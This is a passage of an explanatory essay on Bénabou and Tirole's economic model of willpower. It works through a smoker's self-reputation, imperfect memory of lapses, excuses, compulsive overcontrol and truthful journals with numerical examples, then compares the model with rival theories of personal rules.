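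If she tried on Saturday and recalls no lapse, her information set on Sunday contains three histories: she was strong-willed and held out, she was weak-willed and held out, or she was weak-willed, gave in and forgot. She knew on Saturday which was true, so she has imperfect recall. But she knows what day it is, so she isn't absentminded and can use Bayes' rule in the ordinary way.

### The reputation she needs on Sunday

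Sunday is the last day, so her behavior that afternoon has no effect on later decisions. A strong-willed smoker then holds out and a weak-willed one gives in, provided that

c/s < B − b < c/w

In the morning, she expects B − c from trying if she is strong-willed and b if she is weak-willed. If her reputation by then is r, she tries when

r(B − c) + (1 − r)b > a/γ

The two sides are equal at

r* = (a/γ − b) / (B − c − b)

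which lies between 0 and 1 if b < a/γ < B − c. Above r* she tries, and below it she smokes from the start.

Bénabou and Tirole focus on the case in which b is greater than a, so that abstaining for a morning is better than not abstaining. Saturday's self then wants Sunday's self to try even if she is weak-willed. By Sunday morning, however, the first cigarette is at hand and worth a/γ, which is more than b, so a smoker who is sure that she will give in later won't try to abstain. Saturday's self therefore has to leave Sunday's self with a good opinion of her willpower to get her to try.

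Of the two present biases, a low β makes the weak-willed smoker want to give in on Saturday afternoon, and a γ below 1 makes it possible for Sunday's self to punish that lapse by not trying. If γ were 1, Sunday's self would try regardless of her reputation, because b is greater than a, and a remembered lapse would have no consequences.

### What a lapse costs on Saturday

A strong-willed smoker holds out on Saturday because the benefit of abstaining that day alone outweighs the discomfort. So a smoker who remembers lapsing on Saturday knows she is weak-willed. Her reputation falls to zero, and she doesn't try to abstain on Sunday.

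Now suppose the smoker is weak-willed, and let p be the probability that Sunday's self tries if she recalls no lapse. Holding out on Saturday makes Sunday worth pb + (1 − p)a to her. Giving in makes it worth the same if she forgets the lapse, but only a if she remembers. The lapse therefore costs her λp(b − a) on average. If she discounts Sunday's payoffs by an ordinary factor δ, she is willing to hold out when

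c/w − (B − b) ≤ δλp(b − a)

The left side is how far the afternoon's discomfort, as she feels it, exceeds the benefit of holding out that day. The right side is the value of the reputation she puts at risk. She holds out only if the second is at least as large as the first. Since p cannot exceed 1, fear of a lapse can restrain her only if

c/w < B − b + δλ(b − a)

If b were smaller than a, the weak-willed smoker would not want to persuade Sunday's self to try, because a failed attempt would be worse than not trying. Bénabou and Tirole show that her incentive to protect her reputation can return if she has some chance of being strong-willed tomorrow, because an attempt tomorrow may then be worth making on average.

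The remaining question is what Sunday's self concludes when she recalls no lapse. Let q be the probability that a weak-willed smoker holds out on Saturday. She then reaches Sunday without a remembered lapse with probability 1 − λ(1 − q). By Bayes' rule, the reputation of a smoker who recalls no lapse is

r₂ = r₁ / (r₁ + (1 − r₁)[1 − λ(1 − q)])

This is never lower than r₁, and the rise is greatest when weak-willed smokers often give in and usually remember it.

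### Proposition 1

Proposition 1 of *Willpower and Personal Rules* describes how these decisions fit together when the last condition on λ holds. Once the smoker is trying, the outcome depends on her initial reputation.

If r₁ is at least r*, a weak-willed smoker always holds out on Saturday. Sunday's self learns nothing from a record without lapses, because weak-willed and strong-willed smokers both hold out, but she was already confident enough to try.

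If r₁ is somewhat below r*, that cannot work. Should weak-willed smokers always hold out, a clean record would leave Sunday's self with her initial reputation, which is too low for her to try. Saturday's restraint would then bring no reward, and a weak-willed smoker would give in. But she cannot always give in either, since a clean record would then be such good news that Sunday's self would certainly try, and it would pay to have one. So the weak-willed smoker holds out with a probability q that brings r₂ exactly to r*. Sunday's self is then indifferent, and she tries with the probability p that makes the weak-willed smoker indifferent on Saturday:

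p = [c/w − (B − b)] / [δλ(b − a)]

If r₁ is lower still, a clean record cannot raise r₂ to r* even if weak-willed smokers always give in. Setting q to zero gives the reputation at which this happens:

r̃ = (1 − λ)r* / (1 − λr*)

Below r̃, a weak-willed smoker never holds out.

Trying on Saturday morning also has a cutoff. Bénabou and Tirole prove that it is lower than r*, so a person with the same reputation on both days may be confident enough to try on Saturday but not on Sunday. She has more to gain from trying on Saturday, because fear for her reputation may help her hold out and a clean record may lead her to try again.

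They describe the relation between this cutoff and r̃ as ambiguous, but their conditions imply that the cutoff is never below r̃. A smoker whose reputation is below r̃ knows that she will give in if she is weak-willed and that nothing she could remember would make her try on Sunday. Trying on Saturday is therefore worth no more to her than trying on a last day, and her reputation is too low to make that worthwhile. She would face the afternoon craving only by accident, for instance if there were no cigarettes in the house that morning.

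The proposition gives a unique equilibrium only because Bénabou and Tirole assume that recalling no lapse never lowers the smoker's reputation and that recalling one never raises it. Without this mild restriction on beliefs, there could be an equilibrium when λ is 1 in which both types give in because each expects Sunday's self to treat abstinence as a sign of weakness.

### A worked example

Take a = 2, b = 3, B = 9, c = 3, γ = 0.5, w = 0.48, s = 0.9 and δ = 1, with an initial reputation of 0.25. The numbers are invented, and they satisfy all the conditions of the proposition:

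| Condition | In the example |
|---|---|
| With only one day at stake, the strong-willed hold out and the weak-willed give in | 3.33 < 6 < 6.25 |
| Whether to try on Sunday depends on reputation | 3 < 4 < 6 |
| A failed attempt is better than none | 3 > 2 |
| Fear of a remembered lapse can outweigh the craving | 6.25 < 6 + λ, so λ must exceed 0.25 |

Bénabou and Tirole usually think of willpower as lower under stress, which would put both values of β at or below γ, but here the strong-willed smoker's β is higher than γ. The proof allows this because the two parameters describe responses to different temptations.

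The threshold for trying on Sunday is

r* = (4 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 1/3

so a smoker with a reputation of 0.25 needs some good news about herself. To see how much she can get, imagine twelve smokers like her, three of them strong-willed and nine weak-willed. A clean record brings her reputation to 1/3 only if the strong-willed make up a third of those who recall no lapse. There must therefore be six weak-willed smokers without a remembered lapse and three with one.

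If smokers always remember their lapses, three of the nine weak-willed ones have to give in, so each holds out with probability 2/3. If they remember only half of their lapses, six have to give in for three to remember it, and the probability of holding out falls to 1/3. In general, λ(1 − q) must equal 1/3, which gives

q = 1 − 1/(3λ)

At λ = 0.3, even if all nine weak-willed smokers gave in, only 2.7 of them on average would remember. The three strong-willed smokers would make up 32 percent of the 9.3 with no remembered lapse, just short of the third that Sunday's self requires, so she would not try even with a clean record. The deterrent condition still holds, since 6.25 is less than 6.3, but it applies only if a clean record would lead her to try. A weak-willed smoker who reached Saturday afternoon would therefore give in.

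It remains to check the decision on Saturday morning, when smoking at once is worth 4. With λ = 1, trying is worth

0.25 · 6 + 0.75 · (2/3 · 6 + 1/3 · 3) = 5.25

for Saturday alone. With λ = 0.5 it is worth 4.50, and in both cases trying also raises the value of Sunday, so the smoker tries. With λ = 0.3, trying is worth 0.25 · 6 + 0.75 · 3 = 3.75 and does nothing for Sunday, so she smokes from the start.

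The table's last column gives the expected value of the whole weekend as judged on Friday, when neither the cigarette nor the craving is exaggerated.

| Chance of remembering a lapse (λ) | Weak-willed smoker holds out on Saturday | Smoker tries on Sunday if she recalls no lapse | Value of the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 7.63 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 7.25 |
| 0.3 | Does not try | Does not try | 4.00 |

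In the last row, the smoker never tests her willpower, so she learns nothing about herself. There is a one-in-four chance that she is strong-willed and could abstain on both days, for a payoff of 12 instead of 4.

### Confidence as something to lose

Two smokers can be equally weak-willed and behave differently because they hold different opinions of themselves. With the payoffs of the example and perfect memory of lapses, the outcomes are:

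| Initial reputation | Weak-willed smoker holds out on Saturday | Smoker tries on Sunday if she recalls no lapse | Value of the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Does not try | Does not try | 4.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 6.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 7.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 8.15 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 10.20 |

A confident smoker resists because she has more to lose. If her reputation is 0.40, she will certainly try on Sunday unless she remembers a lapse, so giving in on Saturday puts a whole day's attempt at risk. If her reputation is 0.10, a clean record can bring her to the threshold only if weak-willed smokers usually give in. Bénabou and Tirole compare a smoker's decision not to try with Martin Seligman's account of learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they think they will fail.

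Confidence is useful here even when it is mistaken. The weak-willed smoker with a reputation of 0.40 overrates her willpower, which leads her to abstain on Saturday. She gives in on Sunday afternoon, as every weak-willed smoker does on the last day. Bénabou and Tirole regard the two-day horizon as a simplification and expect a larger effect over a longer period, because each lapse would then put many future attempts at risk.

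### Remembering lapses

A weak-willed smoker with a middling reputation for willpower holds out more often when she is more likely to remember giving in. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why people pay for indulgences by check or put money in labeled envelopes. These practices make overspending harder to forget, though they don't prevent it. A journal may work the same way if the person keeps it honestly.

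They also show that, judged in advance, a person is better off always remembering lapses than never remembering them. They leave open whether every improvement in memory between those extremes helps, but the example shows that some don't. With an initial reputation of 0.30, the weekend is worth 8.15 if the smoker always remembers her lapses and 8.30 if she remembers half of them.

This is because Sunday's self tries less often when memory is better. The weak-willed smoker is indifferent on Saturday only if λp equals 0.25, so doubling λ halves p. Better memory therefore improves Saturday's conduct but reduces the number of attempts on Sunday. At a reputation of 0.25, the gain on Saturday outweighs the loss on Sunday. At 0.30, the loss is larger than the gain, because weak-willed smokers already hold out most of the time on Saturday and have less room to improve.

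### When someone else enforces the rule

Suppose that on Saturday someone else makes the smoker abstain. She gets the full benefit of abstaining that day, but she learns nothing about her willpower because both types would have done the same under compulsion. Her reputation on Sunday is still 0.25, and, left to herself, she smokes from the start. Without Saturday's compulsion, she would have tried again on Sunday with probability 0.19 if she always remembered her lapses, and 0.38 if she remembered half of them.

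Bénabou and Tirole apply this to children with very strict parents. Such children behave well but get no chance to learn whether they could have done so on their own, so as adults they may not trust themselves enough to try. The argument assumes that the children know they were being controlled. A child who didn't notice the pressure might credit her good behavior to her own willpower.

Control guarantees a well-behaved Saturday in exchange for the lost opportunity, and in the example it often does more good than harm. With Saturday enforced, any smoker whose initial reputation is below 1/3 gets 6 on Saturday and 2 on Sunday, for a total of 8. If left alone with perfect memory of lapses, the smoker at 0.25 would get 7.63 and the one at 0.05 would get 4, so both gain from control. The smoker at 0.30 would get 8.15, so she loses. Above 1/3, control changes nothing, because both types would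 have abstained on Saturday and tried on Sunday anyway. Bénabou and Tirole find the same pattern in general, with outside control helping people with low confidence, harming those with intermediate confidence and making no difference to those with high confidence.

Control can also create a demand for more control, which Bénabou and Tirole call dependence. On Sunday morning, after a day of being made to abstain, the smoker values smoking at 4 but would get 6 if someone made her abstain again. So even with the cigarette in front of her, she would rather be compelled than left to choose.

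If she expects to be compelled on Sunday, she behaves worse on Saturday. Her reputation will not affect what she does on Sunday, so she has no reason to protect it. She compares a craving that feels like 6.25 with a benefit of 6, and gives in. Similarly, an employee who usually works under close supervision has little reason to restrain himself on the one afternoon when nobody is watching.

Bénabou and Tirole cite Ainslie's observation that children restrained mainly by parental pressure grow up to use fewer internal controls. The observation fits the model, but it would also hold if parents put more pressure on children who already had trouble controlling themselves. They also contrast their account with Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, in which past consumption builds up a stock of habit that fades during abstinence. That theory has difficulty explaining relapse after a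 long period of forced abstinence. Relapse is easier to explain if self-control depends on reputation, because a person who was prevented from smoking has no evidence that she can refuse a cigarette.

### A later self that corrects for its own forgetting

Bénabou and Tirole look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each self does what is best for it given its beliefs and what it expects later selves to do. Each self forms its beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to what it remembers. Sunday's self has forgotten β and perhaps a lapse, but she knows λ and how often a weak-willed smoker holds out. When she recalls no lapse, she allows for the chance that she has forgotten one.

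As a result, she cannot raise her opinion of herself on average. With λ = 0.5 and an initial reputation of 0.25, three times in four she recalls no lapse and her reputation rises to 1/3, and one time in four she recalls a lapse and it falls to zero. The average is still 0.25. Some weak-willed smokers think too well of themselves, while strong-willed ones think too little of themselves because they can't rule out a forgotten lapse.

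This assumption is demanding for someone whose memory is biased in her favor. In their 2001 chapter, Bénabou and Tirole defend it by arguing that a person who regularly avoids unpleasant memories will probably notice the habit and stop treating the absence of such memories as evidence that nothing unpleasant happened. They add that less sophisticated reasoning leads to similar results as long as people are not too naive.

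*Selective-Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. Its agents are more likely to remember some experiences than others but update their beliefs as if they had remembered everything. Someone who mostly recalls performing well at a task will underestimate its difficulty and take it on too often, and more experience need not correct this. Fudenberg and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that people are partly or completely unaware of the biases in their memory. In one, by Zimmermann (2020), people who scored poorly on an IQ test were more likely to say they could not recall their results, even though a different answer would have paid them more.

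The model's result about memory depends on how much the smoker corrects for forgetting. Suppose Sunday's self assumes that any weak-willed smoker who remembers no lapse held out, and Saturday's self knows this. Her reputation after a clean record is then 1/3 when weak-willed smokers hold out two times in three, whatever λ is. Even a smoker who remembers only 30 percent of her lapses would try on Saturday. As long as λ is above 0.25, remembering more lapses would no longer make a weak-willed smoker more likely to hold out.

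## Excuses, overcontrol and records that can be falsified

So far, a smoker who remembers a lapse has had no excuse for it, because holding out is equally uncomfortable every afternoon. Bénabou and Tirole then let the discomfort vary. A lapse may now mean that her will is weak or that the afternoon was unusually hard, and she has to decide which.

### Weak will or a hard afternoon

The discomfort of holding out is now c_L on an easy afternoon and a larger c_H on a hard one. An afternoon is easy with probability π, whatever the smoker's type. She always remembers whether she gave in, so λ is 1, but she may misremember how hard the afternoon was. She remembers every hard afternoon as hard, but she remembers an easy one as easy only with probability ν, and otherwise as hard.

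When Sunday's self remembers a hard afternoon, the probability that it really was hard is

χ = (1 − π) / (1 − πν)

Bénabou and Tirole's *Technical Appendix for “Willpower and Personal Rules”* describes χ as the credibility of an excuse. If two afternoons in three are easy, χ is 1/3 when the agent never recognizes an easy afternoon and 1 when she always does.

With only one day at stake, a weak-willed smoker gives in on any afternoon, and a strong-willed one gives in only on hard ones. On Sunday morning, trying to abstain is therefore worth b to the weak-willed smoker and

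φ = π(B − c_L) + (1 − π)b

to the strong-willed one. Sunday's self tries if her reputation is at least

r* = (a/γ − b) / (φ − b)

If the payoffs are the same as before (a = 2, b = 3, B = 9, γ = 0.5, s = 0.9, δ = 1), with c_L = 3 and π = 2/3, then φ is 5 and r* is 1/2. The threshold was 1/3 when every afternoon was easy. It is higher now because even a strong-willed smoker sometimes fails.

### Four patterns of behavior

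On Saturday, a strong-willed smoker always holds out if the afternoon is easy, and Bénabou and Tirole assume that a weak-willed one always gives in if it is hard. A strong-willed smoker on a hard afternoon and a weak-willed one on an easy afternoon can each either hold out or give in, so there are four possible patterns of behavior.

| Pattern | Weak-willed, easy afternoon | Weak-willed, hard afternoon | Strong-willed, easy afternoon | Strong-willed, hard afternoon |
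|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Gives in | Gives in | Holds out | Gives in |
| Flexible | Holds out | Gives in | Holds out | Gives in |
| Without exceptions | Holds out | Gives in | Holds out | Holds out |
| Compulsive | Gives in | Gives in | Holds out | Holds out |

Which patterns are possible depends on how much each type gains by holding out. The smoker gains B − b = 6 on the day itself. If holding out also determines whether she tries on Sunday, a weak-willed smoker gains another b − a = 1 and a strong-willed one another φ − a = 3. So a weak-willed smoker will put up with discomfort that feels like 7 at most, and a strong-willed one with discomfort that feels like 9. If an easy afternoon feels worse than 7 to the weak-willed smoker and a hard one feels worse than 9 to the strong-willed one, only the impulsive pattern is possible.

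### What happens when excuses are unreliable

Suppose first that reputation can influence only the weak-willed smoker. Her w is 0.48, so the discomfort of an easy afternoon feels like 6.25 to her. The discomfort of a hard afternoon is 9, which feels like 10 even to a strong-willed smoker, so both types give in on hard afternoons.

Proposition 2 of *Willpower and Personal Rules* covers perfect attribution, where ν is 1. Sunday's self then learns nothing from a lapse on a hard afternoon, since both types would have given in. A lapse on an easy afternoon shows that she is weak-willed, as it did in the simpler model. If her reputation is above 1/2, the weak-willed smoker protects it by resisting on every easy afternoon, so the flexible pattern holds.

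Proposition 3 covers the opposite case, where ν is 0 and every afternoon seems hard in retrospect. The flexible pattern is impossible here. If both types followed it, they would lapse equally often, and Sunday's self would have no reason to think less of a smoker who had lapsed. But then holding out on an easy afternoon would not improve Sunday's opinion of a weak-willed smoker, so she would give in and later remember the afternoon as hard.

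The table shows how often a weak-willed smoker resists smoking on an easy Saturday afternoon. These figures and those below apply to a smoker who has not smoked that morning, whether by choice or because there were no cigarettes in the house.

| Initial reputation | Easy afternoons always recognized (ν = 1) | Easy afternoons never recognized (ν = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
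| 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 |

Below a reputation of 1/2, the excuse makes no difference, because even a smoker with a good excuse would not have enough confidence to try on Sunday. Above 1/2, more confidence leads to less restraint if excuses are unreliable. Among 30 smokers with a reputation of 0.80, 24 would be strong-willed and six weak-willed. If the weak-willed always give in, there will be 14 lapses on average, eight of them by strong-willed smokers on hard afternoons. After a lapse, Sunday's self still thinks she is probably strong-willed, so she tries again. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a principal who accepts claims of hardship more readily from an agent she trusts.

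The smoker does not have to see through every false excuse. Bénabou and Tirole show that, for a reputation above r*, the flexible pattern survives as long as

c_L/w ≤ B − b + δν(b − a)

In the example, this means ν must be at least 0.25. If she recognizes one easy afternoon in four, the risk of having no excuse for a lapse is enough to make her hold out.

A person who can't judge excuses well might do better with a rule against looking for them. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that such a rule could enforce itself, because if she remembered spending time on justifications, she would take this as a sign that she had no good one.

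### Two readings of the same lapse

Now suppose reputation can influence only the strong-willed smoker. A hard afternoon's discomfort of 7 feels like 7.78 to her. The weak-willed smoker's w is 0.4, so even an easy afternoon feels like 7.5, and she always gives in.

Of thirty smokers with a reputation of 0.60, eighteen are strong-willed and twelve are weak-willed. If attribution is perfect and everyone gives in on hard afternoons, a lapse on a hard afternoon leaves a smoker's reputation at 0.60, and she tries again on Sunday. A strong-willed smoker who expects this gives in because the discomfort, 7.78, exceeds the benefit, 6.

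But suppose strong-willed smokers hold out on hard afternoons. Then only weak-willed smokers lapse, so a single lapse reduces a smoker's reputation to zero. A strong-willed smoker who expects this compares 7.78 with 9 and holds out. Either reading of a lapse, forgiving or strict, is therefore correct if the smoker expects it. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which strong-willed smokers hold out on one hard afternoon in three and a lapse leaves a reputation of exactly 1/2.

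Both types are better off with the forgiving reading, but Bénabou and Tirole take no position on whether a person's successive selves could coordinate on it. They similarly find multiple equilibria when reputation can influence both types. With perfect attribution and enough confidence, a smoker may follow either the flexible pattern or the one without exceptions, depending on whether her later self accepts excuses.

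The forgiving reading also requires a reputation of at least 1/2. Below that, Sunday's self would not try after an excused lapse, so the strong-willed smoker has to prove that she is strong-willed. She can do this by holding out on a hard afternoon, because a weak-willed smoker never would.

If the smoker can't tell easy afternoons from hard ones, she needs a better reputation before she can afford to lapse. At 0.60, the forgiving reading fails. The lapses would come from six strong-willed smokers on hard afternoons and all twelve weak-willed ones, so her reputation after a lapse would be only 1/3. The general threshold is

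r̄ = r* / (r* + (1 − r*)χ)

| Chance of recognizing an easy afternoon (ν) | Credibility of an excuse (χ) | Reputation above which a lapse can be forgiven (r̄) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Below r̄, the compulsive pattern is the only equilibrium. Unreliable excuses can therefore make weak-willed people more lenient with themselves and strong-willed people harsher. Bénabou and Tirole present this as a new, testable prediction.

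### Restraint that costs more than it is worth

The strong-willed smoker in this example accepts discomfort of 7 on a hard afternoon for a benefit of 6. Even on Friday, when no craving distorts her judgment, she would rather give in on such an afternoon if that did not affect Sunday. She holds out because she would otherwise lose confidence and smoke all Sunday. Bénabou and Tirole reserve the word "compulsive" for cases like this, where c_H is greater than B − b, and apply the idea to misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. In the model, such people have the usual bias toward the present, but they restrain themselves too much because they fear finding out how strong that bias is. To an outsider, they therefore seem to give the future too much weight.

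People may notice that their own rules are too strict. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson (2002), who asked people to choose in advance what they would receive if they won a lottery. About a quarter chose a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal over cash of equal or greater value. They explained that they would otherwise have spent the money on something like rent. When the alternative to cash was credit toward groceries, 92 percent took the cash. Choosing a luxury fits the theory, since it prevents a later self from being too frugal, but it doesn't show that people are frugal in order to protect their opinion of their willpower.

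The strong-willed smoker loses just as much under a rule without exceptions, but the rule can help a weak-willed smoker. If w is 0.48 instead of 0.4, it can make her hold out on easy afternoons, which is worth 6 to her instead of 3. Under the compulsive pattern, she gives in anyway and then stops trying.

Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, derives such rules without any uncertainty about willpower. In the model, past consumption adds to a stock that strengthens later cravings, and each self bases its choice only on the current size of the stock. Later selves keep consumption low while the stock stays below a certain line, but let consumption rise to a permanently higher level if the stock goes above it. The threat of that rise restrains each self and can even lead people to consume too little. A good excuse doesn't help in this model, because a cigarette smoked on a hard afternoon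 adds as much to the stock as any other. Dong also finds that an unexpected shock can push someone over a line that permits moderate use, whereas a line at complete abstinence withstands such shocks.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a lapse in one activity can also affect others, because they all depend on the same willpower. A person who resolves always to stick to her choices has more to lose from each lapse, so she is more likely to control herself and more likely to become compulsive. She can limit the damage by admitting that she is hopeless at, say, exercise, so that she doesn't take a missed run as evidence about her ability to finish her work. Bénabou and Tirole borrow George Ainslie's term "lapse districts" for such areas.

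### When it is better to forget a lapse

If the smoker forgot all her lapses (λ = 0), she would have no reputation to protect on Saturday. Both types would behave impulsively, and the strong-willed smoker would no longer suffer on hard afternoons for the sake of her reputation. Bénabou and Tirole state that this is always better than the compulsive pattern if c_H > B − b and b > a.

The benefit of forgetting also requires an initial reputation above r*. If the smoker forgets every lapse, a Saturday without a remembered lapse is no evidence of strong will, so her reputation doesn't change. A reputation of 0.60 is high enough for her to try on Sunday, and the weekend is worth 8.4 on average, compared with 7.8 under the compulsive pattern. At 0.40, even a strong-willed smoker doesn't try on Sunday, and the weekend is worth 5.8 with forgetting and 6.9 without it.

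Forgetting helps most when the smoker is confident enough to try again but her excuses are too unreliable for her to forgive a lapse. In the example with ν = 0, this happens when her reputation is between 0.50 and 0.75, where she would otherwise certainly follow the compulsive pattern.

### Why a smoker would keep an honest journal

Keeping a record could help a smoker who forgets too many of her lapses, but she has a reason to lie in it. Bénabou and Tirole quote a passage in which Charles Darwin describes immediately writing down every fact that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favorable ones. The smoker's problem is harder because, after giving in on Saturday evening, she would prefer that Sunday's self never found out.

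Bénabou and Tirole study this by adding a journal to the simpler model, in which the discomfort c is always the same. On Saturday evening, the smoker can write a true account, which takes effort t, write a convincing false one, which takes effort f, or leave the page blank, which takes none. She feels the effort immediately, so a weak-willed smoker experiences it as t/w or f/w. On Sunday morning she reads the journal with probability μ. If she gave in, she also comes across other evidence of the lapse with probability λ, such as a vivid memory or a remark from a friend.

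In the equilibrium they describe, a smoker who held out writes that she did, and one who gave in leaves the page blank. Confessing would take effort and add no information, since anyone who held out would have written it down. If Sunday's self reads that she held out, she tries again with some probability. If she finds a blank page or other evidence of a lapse, or does not read the journal, she smokes from the start.

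This applies when b is greater than a, so that Saturday's self wants Sunday's self to be confident. If trying and failing would be worse than not trying, Saturday's self may be willing to record a lapse, because the record will protect Sunday's self from overconfidence.

### What keeps the journal honest and useful

A false entry is not worth writing if

f/w > δ(1 − λ)μ(b − a)

The right side is the most a weak-willed smoker could gain by lying. The lie helps only if Sunday's self reads the journal and finds no other evidence of what happened. If lying had no downside, a smoker who had given in would always claim to have held out, and Sunday's self would learn no more from reading the entry than from remembering no lapse.

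Proposition 4 also requires the cost of a true entry to lie within a certain range. Write k for c/w − (B − b), the amount by which the discomfort, as a weak-willed smoker feels it, exceeds the day's benefit. The condition is

(1 − λ)k / [λ(1 − w)] < t/w < δμ(b − a) − k

If t is too high, a weak-willed smoker won't hold out and write about it, even if the entry is certain to make her try on Sunday whenever she reads it. More surprisingly, t can also be too low. A weak-willed smoker will hold out only if the entry makes an attempt on Sunday likely enough to justify both the discomfort and the effort of writing. An entry that takes more effort must therefore lead to more attempts on Sunday, which also benefits the strong-willed smoker.

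The last section's smoker, with a reputation of 0.25 and a w of 0.48, remembered half her lapses. If she keeps a journal with t = 0.24 and reads it on nine mornings in ten, k is 0.25 and the condition holds, since 0.48 < 0.50 < 0.65. Lying must take more than 0.216 in effort. That is less than t, so a lie doesn't have to take more effort than the truth, although Bénabou and Tirole expect that it usually would, because the smoker must invent a story and check it for inconsistencies.

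| | No journal | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed smoker holds out on Saturday | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Smoker who held out on Saturday tries on Sunday | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Value of the weekend | 7.25 | 8.20 |

A perfect memory for lapses would make the weekend worth 7.63, and the journal makes it worth more. If true entries were free, the journal would only match that figure. A smoker who held out would then try on Sunday with probability 0.25, so a strong-willed smoker would be worse off than with no journal.

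These gains depend on her reading the record. In this example, Proposition 4 applies only if she reads it on more than 75 percent of mornings. But reading it more often makes a false entry more tempting, because Sunday's self is more likely to see it. So a record helps if someone is likely to read it and there is a strong enough deterrent to lying in it. The more likely the record is to be read, the stronger that deterrent has to be.

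Bénabou and Tirole apply the same analysis to resolutions. Someone who has resolved to save can check her accounts each evening, which is like writing a true journal entry. She can also make excuses, which is like writing a false entry, or avoid thinking about her accounts, which is like leaving the page blank. A solemn oath or a memorable date makes her more likely to remember the resolution the next day, much as leaving the journal open on the breakfast table makes her more likely to read it.

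### False entries and missing ones

Real diaries suggest how easy it can be to make a false entry. Stone, Shiffman and colleagues (2002), in *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries*, compared patients' claims about their pain diaries with what they had done. The patients claimed to have kept to the schedule more than 90 percent of the time, but the true figure was 11 percent, according to *Reflections on the Optimal Use of eDiaries for Data Collection*. *Factors That Influence the Use of Electronic Diaries in Health Care* adds that patients have filled in paper diaries in the parking lot before an appointment, and that on a third of days the diaries contained entries even though nobody had opened them.

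These patients' false entries show that people can easily fill in a paper diary after the fact. An electronic diary that stamps each entry with the date and time makes this harder. The false entries are not direct evidence of lying to oneself, because the patients were writing for researchers and clinicians.

A bathroom scale that uploads each reading makes the record harder to falsify, but its owner can still avoid stepping on it. In *Frequency of Self-Weighing and Weight Change*, Vuorinen, Helander and colleagues (2021) studied 9,768 users of such scales. Of these users, 72.5 percent had at least one gap of thirty days or more between weigh-ins, and they gained an average of 0.85 kg over their gaps. Those who were obese at the start gained an average of 1.37 kg.

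A gap in the readings was therefore bad news on average, as a blank page is in the journal model. But the study was observational, so it cannot distinguish people who avoided the scale because they expected bad news from those who gained weight because they had stopped checking. Some may have been on vacation, where they ate more and didn't have their scale.

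## Rival explanations of why one's own past acts carry weight

In Bénabou and Tirole's model of willpower, a smoker fears a lapse because of what she would learn about herself from it. But a lapse could also matter because it breaks an agreement with her later selves, or because learning something bad about herself hurts even if it changes nothing else. These explanations differ in what they require her to remember, and most require that she not know her own motives.

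### Selves that punish a lapse

George Ainslie treats a person's successive states as parties to a bargain. Bénabou and Tirole quote his description of personal rules as "promises to cooperate with the individual's own subsequent motivational states." A self keeps its promise because it expects later selves to keep theirs only if it keeps its own. In 1994, David Laibson analyzed an endlessly repeated game of this kind, in which the selves know how strong their present bias is.

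Suppose a smoker faces the same choice every day. A cigarette gives her immediate pleasure worth 3 and does later harm worth 5, but she counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. Today's cigarette therefore looks worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and if nothing else were at stake she would smoke it. Now suppose each day's self abstains if every earlier self has abstained, and smokes otherwise. Seen from today, each later day of smoking is worth 3 − 5 = −2, which she halves to −1. If she also discounts by 10 percent for each day of waiting, all the later days together are worth −(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −9. Smoking today would bring a gain of 0.5 and a later loss of 9, so she abstains. Her later selves really would smoke after a lapse, because each would expect the others to smoke whatever it did, and would then prefer to smoke too.

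In general, let g be the pleasure, h the harm and δ the daily discount factor. Let λ be the probability that later selves remember a lapse, and suppose that a lapse tomorrow's self has forgotten is gone for good. The smoker abstains if

g − βh ≤ λβ(h − g) · δ/(1 − δ)

With the numbers above, this condition is 0.5 ≤ 9λ, so even a one-in-eighteen chance of remembering is enough. But if λ is zero, tomorrow's self has the same information whether or not she smoked today, so it will act the same way in either case. She smokes because doing so doesn't affect whether she is punished.

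The punishment requires a trace of the act, which need not be a memory. In Dong's model of bright-line rules, later selves respond to a stock of past consumption, which could affect a smoker's cravings even if she had forgotten every cigarette.

The bargaining account does not require a hidden type. The threat works just as well if the smoker knows exactly how weak her will is and remembers every craving perfectly. Self-reputation, however, can restrain her only if she might forget the craving.

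Bénabou and Tirole object that the repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. In the example, the selves could also smoke every day, or abstain except on Sundays, and the theory doesn't determine which rule they will follow. Their own model only partly avoids this problem, since it can have several equilibria once the discomfort of holding out varies.

They also object that the selves would be tempted to forgive. On the morning after a lapse, the rule requires the smoker to smoke forever, which is worth 0.5 − 9 = −8.5 to her. Returning to permanent abstinence is worth 0, so she would rather overlook the lapse, even though that means going without a cigarette that day. If she foresees this, the threat won't deter her. In a learning model, by contrast, a lapse changes her opinion of herself, and she cannot restore that opinion by agreeing to start again.

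Ainslie's idea can also be read without punishment. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, compare it to Kant's categorical imperative: if I fail now, I will fail on every later occasion of this type. This form of plan-wide control requires no memory. A smoker who could not tell one day from another would compare abstaining every day with smoking every day, and abstain. But she has to treat today's choice as evidence about her other choices, which a follower of causal decision theory would not do. A real smoker also knows which day it is, so she can always tell herself that today is an exception.

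### Conduct as news about oneself

Prelec and Bodner's own theory does not need a series of selves. It divides the mind at a single moment into a part that chooses and a part that judges. The choosing part acts on a trait θ, such as generosity, that the judging part cannot discover by introspection. The judging part sees the choice and revises its opinion. An act x yields

Total utility = u(x, θ) + κ · Σ V(θ) · [f(θ | x) − f(θ)]

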